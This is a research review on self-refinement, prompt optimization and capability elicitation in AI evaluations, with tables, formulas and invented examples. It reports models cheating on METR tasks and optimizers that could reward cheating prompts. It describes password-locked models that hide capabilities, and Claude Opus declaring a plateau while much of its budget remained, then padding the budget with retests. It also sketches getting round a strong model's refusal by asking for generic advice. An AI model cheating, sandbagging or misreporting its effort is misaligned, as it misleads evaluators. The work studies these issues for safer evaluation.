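The controls used by Ning and colleagues also apply to self-refinement, though their numbers don't apply directly because they paired different models. A test of self-refinement should compare a model's revisions with fresh attempts by the same model, using the same stopping rule and budget.

In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) ran this comparison on 378 short Python tasks with three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder. Each model had up to eight retries after a failed program and stopped as soon as one passed. The conditions differed only in the input the model received before each retry.

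| Tasks solved | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retry | 56.6% | 59.8% | 70.9% |
| Retry with the task alone | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Also its failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Also the test results | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| Also a request to diagnose the failure first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

The 1.5B model seems to gain 12.2 points from test feedback when compared with no retry, but it scores 6.1 points lower than it does with fresh attempts. Verma attributes the loss to anchoring. When a model could see its failed program, 33% to 68% of its retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% when it started afresh. Writing a diagnosis made the models less likely to repeat themselves, but even at 7B the advantage over fresh attempts was only 0.8 points, which could be chance.

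Anchoring harmed stronger models less. Verma added two models from another family and a version of the 1.5B model at full numerical precision. Seeing the failed program lowered performance by 13.8 points for a model that initially solved 20% of the tasks, but by only 1.9 points for one that initially solved 71%. The gap probably arises because a stronger model's failed program is closer to a correct one, so editing it does less harm. This could explain why strong models gain more from refinement even if they are no better at analysing errors.

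*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared several methods with majority voting when the model generated the same number of tokens for each. It tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights on problems from GSM8K and MATH-500. No method reliably beat voting. At 7B, Self-Refine and a version of Reflexion that always retries still scored 3.6 to 10.1 points below voting. The usual version of Reflexion, which retries only when the model judges its answer to be wrong, never retried at 1.5B because the model judged every answer correct.

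Mirzaei's results seem to contradict those of Bilal and colleagues, whose 1.5B model did far better with refinement than with voting. Unequal amounts of compute probably explain much of the difference, because Bilal and colleagues compared a vote over eight solutions with a loop that calls the model about a hundred times per problem.

Larger models did get better at choosing among their answers. Mirzaei had each model write eight answers and pick the best, then compared that pick with the most common of the eight. The model's pick scored 8.0 and 11.3 points lower on the two benchmarks at 1.5B, but only 2.0 and 1.3 points lower at 7B. Within this range of sizes, the models' judgement was never worth the extra computation.

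### The luckiest of several prompts

Prompt refinement has a further problem, because it usually tests several prompts and keeps the best. Even if none of them is better than the original, one will probably look better by luck. Suppose that the program tests $k$ prompts on the same $n$ questions, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation, across questions, of the difference between a new prompt's score and the original's. The average difference then has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, and the best of the $k$ prompts will appear to gain roughly

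$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{2\ln k}$$

Giummarra and colleagues applied this to a run in which GEPA tested nine prompts on 100 HotpotQA questions, with $\sigma = 0.181$. The standard error is 1.8 points and $\sqrt{2\ln 9}$ is about 2.1, so luck alone could produce an apparent gain of about 3.8 points. The chosen prompt gained 1.3 points on these questions but scored 0.8 points below the original on 500 new ones.

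The formula overstates the effect when $k$ is small. Hu and Tang (2026) note in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that for four prompts the square root is 1.67, but the correct factor is 1.03. For nine prompts, the correct factor is about 1.49, which lowers the estimated gain from luck from 3.8 points to 2.7. This is close to the median of 2.6 points in a simulation by Giummarra and colleagues. Both calculations treat the prompts as independent, although a model's rewrites of one instruction tend to be similar.

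Two runs on MATH-500 show why the number of questions and prompts matters. In both, the chosen text had gained six points on the questions used to select it. GEPA had tested three prompts on 100 questions, where luck would produce a gain of 4.9 points or more only 5% of the time, and its gain held up on new problems. The other optimizer had run 20 tests on 50 questions, where luck would typically produce a gain of 6.2 points, and its gain shrank to 0.4 points on new problems.

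Hu and Tang measured the effect over whole loops, in which Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for up to 20 rounds. With 16 selection questions, the final score on those questions was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on new ones. With 256 selection questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In one test of GEPA with 16 questions, where the task was to sort bank customers' messages into 77 categories, the apparent gain was 18.8 points and the real gain was 1.2.

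Selection noise inflates the scores a program uses to choose prompts, but not scores on fresh questions. It therefore can't explain gains on a separate test set, such as those Qwen3 8B made with GEPA. It can distort comparisons that rely on the selection scores, particularly if one model's answers change more from prompt to prompt, because that model has a larger $\sigma$. It can also lower actual performance by letting a bad prompt through. Hu and Tang found that after the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of new instructions were better than the one they would replace.

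### Two optimizers tested on two models

The runs that Giummarra and colleagues analysed come from a study of two optimizers, GEPA and SkillOpt. SkillOpt edits a document of advice and keeps an edit only if the score on a selection set rises. The solvers were DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the new text for both, so this wasn't self-refinement either. All scores are from questions that the optimizers hadn't used. The HotpotQA score is F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words.

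| | One-line prompt | GEPA | SkillOpt | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, DeepSeek | 85.2% | 90.8% | 85.6% | 87.2% |
| MATH-500, Qwen | 82.8% | 90.4% | 86.4% | 86.8% |
| HotpotQA, DeepSeek | 81.5 | 80.9 | 75.3 | 79.4 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen | 82.2 | 82.2 | 78.9 | 79.7 |

GEPA clearly helped both models on MATH-500. On HotpotQA, nothing beat the one-line prompt, and GEPA kept that prompt for Qwen. This would be expected if there was almost no room for improvement, though a different search might have found a better prompt. The result doesn't contradict the large gains that Agrawal and colleagues reported for GEPA on HotpotQA, because their system had to search Wikipedia and a prompt could improve its queries. The models here were given ten paragraphs that already included the two they needed.

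SkillOpt's losses came partly from a plausible edit that told DeepSeek to include qualifying details, as in "8,211 at the 2010 census" instead of "8,211". SkillOpt accepted the edit even though it raised the score on the selection questions by only 0.8 points. On new questions, DeepSeek's answers became longer and matched the reference answers less well.

Giummarra and colleagues also examined the 18 MATH-500 problems that DeepSeek got right only with GEPA's prompt. In 12, DeepSeek had originally used up its 4,096 tokens without giving a final answer in the required box. In the other six, its original answer was mathematically right but in the wrong format, such as 106 instead of 106°. They found no case in which the new prompt had corrected faulty mathematics. This supports the guess by Melcer and colleagues that prompt refinement mostly fixes the answer format and general habits.

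Qwen's gain is harder to interpret. The new prompt corrected 22 wrong answers and made 3 correct ones wrong. One request timed out under each prompt, so fewer timeouts can't explain the gain. But a higher score on finished requests doesn't show that the model reasons better, and Giummarra and colleagues don't claim that it does.

Such gains are still useful to anyone who needs answers in a fixed format, but they complicate comparisons between strong and weak models. A weak model that doesn't follow format instructions, or a strong one whose reasoning runs too long, can gain many points from a prompt that adds no information about the subject.

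### A fixed rank or a moving threshold

If refinement does need a strong model, "strong" could mean near the top of its generation, or above some level of ability that later small models can also reach. A requirement based on rank seems unlikely, because a refinement loop doesn't depend on which other models exist. But rank could still appear to matter if researchers keep choosing tests that are hard for the best current models, because the small models of the day would then always lack the skills those tests require.

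Hu and Tang provide a partial test, having run similar loops on models from two generations. Each model improved its own one-sentence instruction for sorting questions into 50 types. On new questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B gained 14 to 24 points, depending on the number of selection questions, and Qwen2.5-7B gained 14 to 20. The newer Qwen3.5-4B gained 37 to 39, although it is smaller than the older 7B model. When Qwen2.5-14B wrote the instructions for the 1.5B model, the smaller model gained 26 to 33 points, so its own instructions had been limiting its gain.

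These results favour the idea of a capability threshold that newer small models have passed, at least on this task. But almost all of the 4B model's gain came from its first rewrite. When it started from an instruction that was already good, only 5% of its rewrites improved it. The model had become good at turning a vague instruction into a clear one, which is a more limited skill than learning steadily from mistakes.

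On harder tasks, small models still have trouble. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) gave small models the right answers to questions they had missed and asked them to write themselves hints. Accuracy rose by only 4.4%, and the hints that worked differed little in meaning from those that didn't.

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes a "capability threshold" for models that train on their own revisions. A Gemma model with one billion weights often changed correct solutions to wrong ones, while models with 12 billion or more used feedback better. A model with four billion improved at logic puzzles about two or three people, but training on its own revisions didn't enable it to solve puzzles about six to eight. The threshold therefore seems to depend on task difficulty. It may also depend on the model family, since other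 researchers have reported self-improvement in models with 1.5 to 3 billion weights.

The underlying abilities may improve gradually, without a sharp threshold. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that small reasoning models often express doubt and start to reconsider, but that this raises their chance of success less than it does for larger models. In Verma's experiment, too, the harm from seeing a failed program shrank gradually as the models got better. Gradual improvement can still look like a threshold in the final score, because accuracy starts to rise only when a model fixes more answers than it breaks. A newer small model can pass that point on an easy task but not on a hard one.

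## What the dependence means for measuring a model's capabilities

A test score is a lower bound on what a model can do, because a model that fails a task might have succeeded with a better prompt or better tools. Evaluators therefore try to get the best performance they can from a model, which is called capability elicitation. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites an earlier result in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on a set of software problems with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavier elicitation.

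Developers base decisions about release and safeguards partly on such scores. OpenAI's safety framework, for example, defines a "Critical" level of capability in AI self-improvement. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, judged that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached it. If a judgement like this is based on a score that is too low, a developer may release a model with too few safeguards.

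A score is a lower bound on a model's capability only if the successes are genuine. METR estimates the length of task, in working time for a human expert, that each model has a 50% chance of completing. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours if attempts that involved cheating counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered neither figure robust, and believes that prompt wording can affect how often a model cheats. So a prompt optimizer that keeps whatever raises the score could select prompts that encourage cheating. The problem is probably growing, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

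### How evaluators elicit

In the basic procedure from METR's guidelines (2024), evaluators divide their tasks into a development set and a test set. They run the model on the development set, look for the main causes of failure, improve the prompt, the tools or the model's training, and repeat. Then they measure the model on the test set. This is much like prompt refinement with people as the critics, so a model that is bad at diagnosing its own errors is at less of a disadvantage.

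The guidelines also sort failures by how easily they can be fixed. A failure is "spurious" if one simple fix works on nearly all tasks, such as when an agent submits its answer without checking it, with plenty of budget left. A "real" failure has no obvious fix, such as when a model struggles to use information from earlier in its context. In a middle group, a fix helps on some tasks and causes trouble on others. Evaluators may correct spurious failures even on the test set, but they must leave real ones uncorrected.

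By this standard, never reviewing its work is a spurious failure for a model, which a reminder might fix, while reviewing the work and reaching the wrong diagnosis is probably a real one. METR described the categories as informed guesses and hadn't tested whether failures divide this way.

The current procedure is similar. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, evaluators use a small development set to choose a scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and manages its loop of actions. They fix spurious failures and then run the model six times on each task in a larger test set. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

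Most of these measurements use one of two scaffolds. In ReAct, the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. Triframe adds some self-criticism before each action. One copy of the model suggests a strategy, several propose actions, and others compare the proposals. The agent then carries out the highest-rated one. Triframe uses the model's judgement of its own proposals, but doesn't require the model to explain a past failure or turn the explanation into a standing instruction.

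METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared these scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, commercial scaffolds that developers had tuned for their own models. Neither comparison showed a significant difference. Across many resamplings of the tasks, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples with Opus 4.5, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5% with GPT-5.

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, released by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2025, comes closer to self-refinement. Its techniques include scaffolds that guide a model through repeated revisions, and groups of copies that criticise each other's work. It also calls for a suitable baseline, precautions against leaking test data, and the reporting of negative results.

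So evaluators do use parts of self-refinement. But neither organisation mentions automatic prompt optimizers such as GEPA in these accounts of its methods. One likely reason is that an optimizer may need hundreds of attempts at practice tasks, and an agent can take a long time over each one. A small development set would also make it easy to choose a prompt that had scored well by chance. NAAIMES (2026), a more general best-practice document for AI evaluations, doesn't settle whether evaluators should use optimizers, because it leaves the design of scaffolds to other guides.

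Developers also influence outside evaluations. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, presumably one without the usual safeguards, and instructions for setting up its Codex scaffold. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran only a few tests of its own. METR's (2026) assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic included in its own report on the model, also relied partly on information from Anthropic. If a developer elicits its model's capabilities poorly, its scores will be too low, and so will an assessment that relies on them.

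### Gains expressed as training compute

In 2023, researchers tried to put the gains from different elicitation methods on a common scale. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, asked how much more training compute a model would have needed to improve as much without the method. Suppose that a model trained with compute $C$ reaches a certain score with the method, and that reaching it without the method would take compute $C'$. The compute-equivalent gain is then

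$$\frac{C'}{C}$$

One of Davidson and colleagues' examples, Language Agent Tree Search (LATS), includes self-refinement. The model explores several possible next steps, estimates how promising each one is and reflects on its failures. On HumanEval, GPT-3.5 with LATS outscored GPT-4 with an ordinary prompt. The researchers estimated that GPT-4 had used about ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5, so the gain from LATS was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training compute.

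They got a much larger figure on HotpotQA. GPT-4 scored 15 points higher than GPT-3.5 there, and LATS scored 39 points higher than a simple ReAct agent. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points, then 39 points correspond to a gain of

$$10^{39/15} \approx 400$$

Davidson and colleagues call this estimate very uncertain because they based the relation between compute and score on only two models. On programming problems, LATS also used about 80 times as much compute as answering directly, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from reflection and how much from more attempts.

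Most of the methods they reviewed had a gain above 5, and some above 20, though none of the estimates came from their own experiments. They recommended testing for dangerous capabilities with the best enhancements available. Because later methods might add more, they also suggested a safety buffer, where a developer brings in protective measures before a model reaches a dangerous level. In 2023, for instance, Anthropic counted a task as passed if its model succeeded in 10% of attempts.

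### When a weak model gains nothing

If a weak model refines its own prompt and its score stays the same, the model may lack the capability, or it may have it but be too poor a critic to bring it out. The second effect can be large. Code Llama 13B's repairs of its own programs succeeded four times as often when GPT-4 explained the errors.

Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, may bring out a capability that a prompt search has missed. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) describes models that researchers trained to show a capability only when given a password. When the researchers tried to bring out the capability without the password, fine-tuning worked best. Fine-tuning on a few solved tasks is therefore a useful second test when self-refinement fails. If the model improves quickly, it probably had most of the skill already. However, the models in the study were trained to show the capability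 only with a password, and fine-tuning may be less effective on a model that is just bad at analysing its errors.

Such models can also be used to check the procedure, as the METR guidelines suggest. An evaluator could run a self-refinement loop on a model known to have a hidden capability. If the loop doesn't find it, then failing to find one in another model is only weak evidence that there is none.

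### When two models each refine themselves

A comparison between two self-refining models mixes their skill at the task with their skill at refining. Here is an invented example:

| | Standard prompt | Own refined prompt | Prompt from the same outside critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 62% | 62% |
| Model B | 55% | 58% | 67% |

A scores four points higher than B when each model uses prompts it wrote itself, but B scores five points higher when both get help from the same critic. A is the better refiner, and B is probably the better solver. The middle column is suited to predicting how the models will do if they have to improve without help, but not to estimating what a skilled user could get out of B.

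Using the same scaffold for every model doesn't make the comparison entirely fair either, because different scaffolds suit different models. Starace tested five models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that involve searching the web and reading files. The scaffolds were ReAct, one that made a plan and then carried it out, and one that added a rater, which reviewed the work and could ask for changes.

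Starace had predicted that the strongest models would depend less on the scaffold, but the results didn't support this. On the harder tasks, GPT-5.5's best and worst scaffolds were 6 points apart, while Claude Opus 4.7's were 14 points apart. The gap for Opus grew to 28 points when Starace left out runs affected by a software fault. The larger figure needs some caution because the fault affected the two more elaborate scaffolds most, and the remaining runs may have been on easier questions. The ReAct scaffold also had different tools, so not all of the gap comes from how the scaffolds organised the work.

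Evaluators don't always put equal effort into eliciting each model's capabilities. Starace notes that in its original time-horizon research, METR spent two to three weeks of engineering time tuning scaffolds for two models and less on the others. But rankings may be more stable than the scores behind them. Starace also cites a comparison of 33 scaffolds in which changing the scaffold made scores harder to predict but left the rank order stable.

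### When the estimate comes from small models

Researchers often try a method on small models first because they are cheap to run. If stronger models refine themselves better, these tests will underestimate how much the method helps larger models. Davidson and colleagues noticed that the enhancements they reviewed often helped larger models more, and they avoided extrapolating a gain from one scale to another.

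Some invented scores show how far off an extrapolation can be. Each model here has ten times the training compute of the one before.

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without refinement | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| With refinement | 40% | 55% | 70% |

In a test on the small model, refinement appears worthless. For the large model, refinement improves performance as much as the last tenfold increase in compute did, so if that trend continues, the compute-equivalent gain is about 10.

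Even for the large model, the answer depends on the question. Matching its refined score of 70% without refinement would take 10 times as much compute, but using refinement to reach 60% would reduce the compute needed by a factor of only about 4.6. The second figure assumes a straight line between the refined scores of the medium and large models, which reaches 60% a third of the way along, at about 2.2 times the medium model's compute. As Davidson and colleagues point out, the two answers agree only if the method is equally effective at every scale.

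The dependence also matters for forecasts. UK AISI suggests that elicitation experiments could help to predict future capabilities, since the best score that elicitation gets from a model today may resemble the ordinary score of a later model. Extrapolating from the unrefined scores in the table would put the next model at 70%, while following the last step in the refined scores would put it at 85%. But the gain from refinement may not keep growing, and it could shrink again as headroom runs out. Testing the method on models of several sizes, including one close to the size of interest, is safer than relying on either trend.

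### When a strong model stops too early

Strong models can also fall well short of their best as refiners. In June 2026, researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 improve a prompt that the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 used to write poems. A hidden judge scored the poems, and Opus had to work out what scored well by trying out prompts, with only a fixed number of scores available.

Two kinds of change helped:

- General advice: Opus was told that the task was learnable and that a near-perfect score was possible. It also received tips such as running controlled comparisons and inspecting both high- and low-scoring poems.
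- Context resets: when Opus submitted a prompt, a fresh copy took over with that prompt, a summary and the earlier results.

Together, these roughly doubled the final score at every budget. The advice had an even larger effect on GPT-5.5. Adding only the statement that high scores were attainable raised its result from 0.133 to 0.412 with a budget of 1,000 scores.

Pushing the model to continue was less effective. In one version, Opus received a message to work harder each time it submitted. In 13 of 15 such runs with the largest budget, it eventually claimed that it had run out of useful ideas or reached a plateau, although the runs had more than half of their budget left on average. In another version, Opus had to use 95% of the budget before it could finish. It used up the rest by retesting old prompts in large batches.

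These results come from a single kind of task with five hidden judges, and some of the gain has other explanations. The resets led Opus to use more computation, about 2.4 times as many tokens in one comparison where the number of scores was nearly the same. The statement about attainable scores was also true, and the researchers could make it because they had designed the task. An evaluator usually doesn't know what scores are attainable. Still, the models clearly had a prompt-refining ability they didn't use by default, so one weak run isn't good evidence of a strong critic's limits.

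Not everyone expects current models to have much hidden capability. In the discussion of *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, one contributor guesses that the gap between what models show and what they could show has stayed the same or shrunk since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning now elicits much of that capability during training. The contributor allows that the gap may be larger on messy tasks whose results are hard to check. Learning a hidden judge's taste in poetry seems to be such a task.

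### Help from a stronger critic

Users can pair a weak model with a stronger critic, as the standard DSPy configuration does, instead of having it analyse its own errors. A model's self-refined score is therefore not an upper limit on what outsiders can get from it. UK AISI notes that malicious users differ in their technical skill, subject knowledge and computing resources. They can also differ in which critic they choose.

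The pairing matters most when the strong model can't do the task itself, for example because it may be too expensive to run on every question or may refuse a harmful request that a small open model complies with. The strong model might also refuse to write the prompts, but a user could ask it for general advice on a harmless task of the same type.

A gain from a stronger critic is harder to interpret, because the critic may put its own knowledge into the prompt. The gain then comes more from teaching the solver something new than from eliciting what it could already do. For instance, the prompt that gave Qwen3-4B the ratio √(3/8) may have supplied a fact that the model couldn't have produced itself. By contrast, the rule that a second Wikipedia search should look for whatever the first one missed contains no specialist knowledge. It mainly gets the solver to use its search tool properly.

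The METR guidelines similarly treat a failure as spurious if it results from the absence of general advice that could go into the prompt for every task, and they allow evaluators to add that advice. They count a model's need for a task-specific hint as a real limitation.

Several tests can help to separate the two, though none is decisive:

- **New tasks.** If the prompt helps only on the practice questions, it may contain their answers. But a list of formulas would help on new tasks too, and it would still be teaching.
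- **Reading the prompt.** A person or a program can look for answers, facts and worked solutions. This will catch a copied answer more reliably than a hint that gives away the method.
- **Other solvers.** Knowledge that a prompt supplies should help solvers that lack it and do little for those that have it. A correction of one model's bad habit may not transfer at all.
- **Asking the solver.** An evaluator can ask the solver for the facts in the prompt without showing it the prompt. If it already knows them, the prompt was probably a reminder.

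When a weaker model writes a prompt for a stronger one, the stronger model presumably already knows most of what the weaker one could teach it. The gain that GPT-4.1 mini got from Qwen3 8B's prompts therefore looks more like elicitation than teaching. However, Qwen wrote those prompts using practice questions with feedback, so some of the information in them may have come from the feedback.

Knowledge in the prompt counts as much as knowledge in the weights when measuring what a user could do with a small model and a good prompt, but only elicitation counts when measuring what the model learned in training. The distinction between eliciting knowledge and supplying it also matters when extrapolating from small models to the strongest ones. Davidson and colleagues point out that training on a larger model's explanations can't improve the largest models, which have no better teacher. For the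 same reason, a gain that a small model gets from a stronger critic's knowledge may disappear for the strongest model, unless human experts act as the critic.

### A comparison that separates the explanations

A single experiment can address most of these problems if it gives each solver three kinds of second chance. Suppose that three models attempt 400 programming tasks. After a failed attempt, each model continues in three separate conditions:

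- Plain retries: the solver sees only the task again.
- Own critic: the solver explains the failure and then writes a new program.
- Stronger critic: a stronger model explains the failure, and the solver writes the new program.

Every condition uses the same tests to decide when to stop, and a separate set of hidden tests determines the final score. The cost per task is also the same. If it is five cents, all of it can be spent on new programs in the plain-retry condition, while the other two conditions allow fewer attempts because some of the money goes to explanations. The scores below are invented.

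| Solver | First attempt | Plain retries | Own critic | Stronger critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40% | 52% | 49% | 61% |
| Medium | 60% | 70% | 71% | 78% |
| Large | 80% | 85% | 90% | 91% |

Compared with plain retries, criticizing its own work costs the small model 3 points, while the medium model gains 1 and the large model gains 5. The table's columns for first attempts and self-criticism don't show this difference, because the three models improve by similar amounts between them (9, 11 and 10 points). Only the comparison with retries shows how much the models' own error analysis helped at that compute budget.

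The differences between the last two columns are 12, 7 and 1 points. The small model could use good explanations but couldn't write them. The large model's explanations were nearly as useful as the stronger critic's, so its ability to critique wasn't limiting its performance much.

Some of these differences could be chance. If two conditions disagree on a share $d$ of $n$ tasks, the standard error of the difference between them is roughly

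$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

With $d=0.15$ and $n=400$, the standard error is 1.9 points. The small model's loss of 3 points is inconclusive, and the medium model's gain of 1 point isn't evidence of improvement. The large model's gain of 5 points is more than twice the standard error, and the small model's 12-point gain with the stronger critic is more than six times the standard error.

The large model leads the small one by 41 points when each uses its own critic, but by only 30 with the stronger critic. An evaluator who reported 49% for the small model would understate by 12 points what a user could get by pairing it with the stronger critic. But if that critic could solve 93% of the tasks by itself, a user with free access to it would have little reason to use the small model.

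Two extra conditions would help show whether the small model's 12-point gain came from teaching. In one, the stronger critic can describe what the program does wrong but can't suggest another algorithm. If the small model's score fell from 61% to about 50%, the critic had mostly been supplying solutions. If it stayed near 59%, the diagnosis itself was useful. In the other, the critic sees the task but not the failed program. If its advice worked just as well, the gain came from the critic's knowledge of the task, not from its analysis of the error.

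If the small model instead scored about 5% in every condition, the result would be harder to interpret. The evaluator would have good reason to suspect that the model lacked the skill, but the stronger critic might have explained the errors in a way the model couldn't use. It would be worth fine-tuning the model on a few solved tasks before concluding that the capability was missing.
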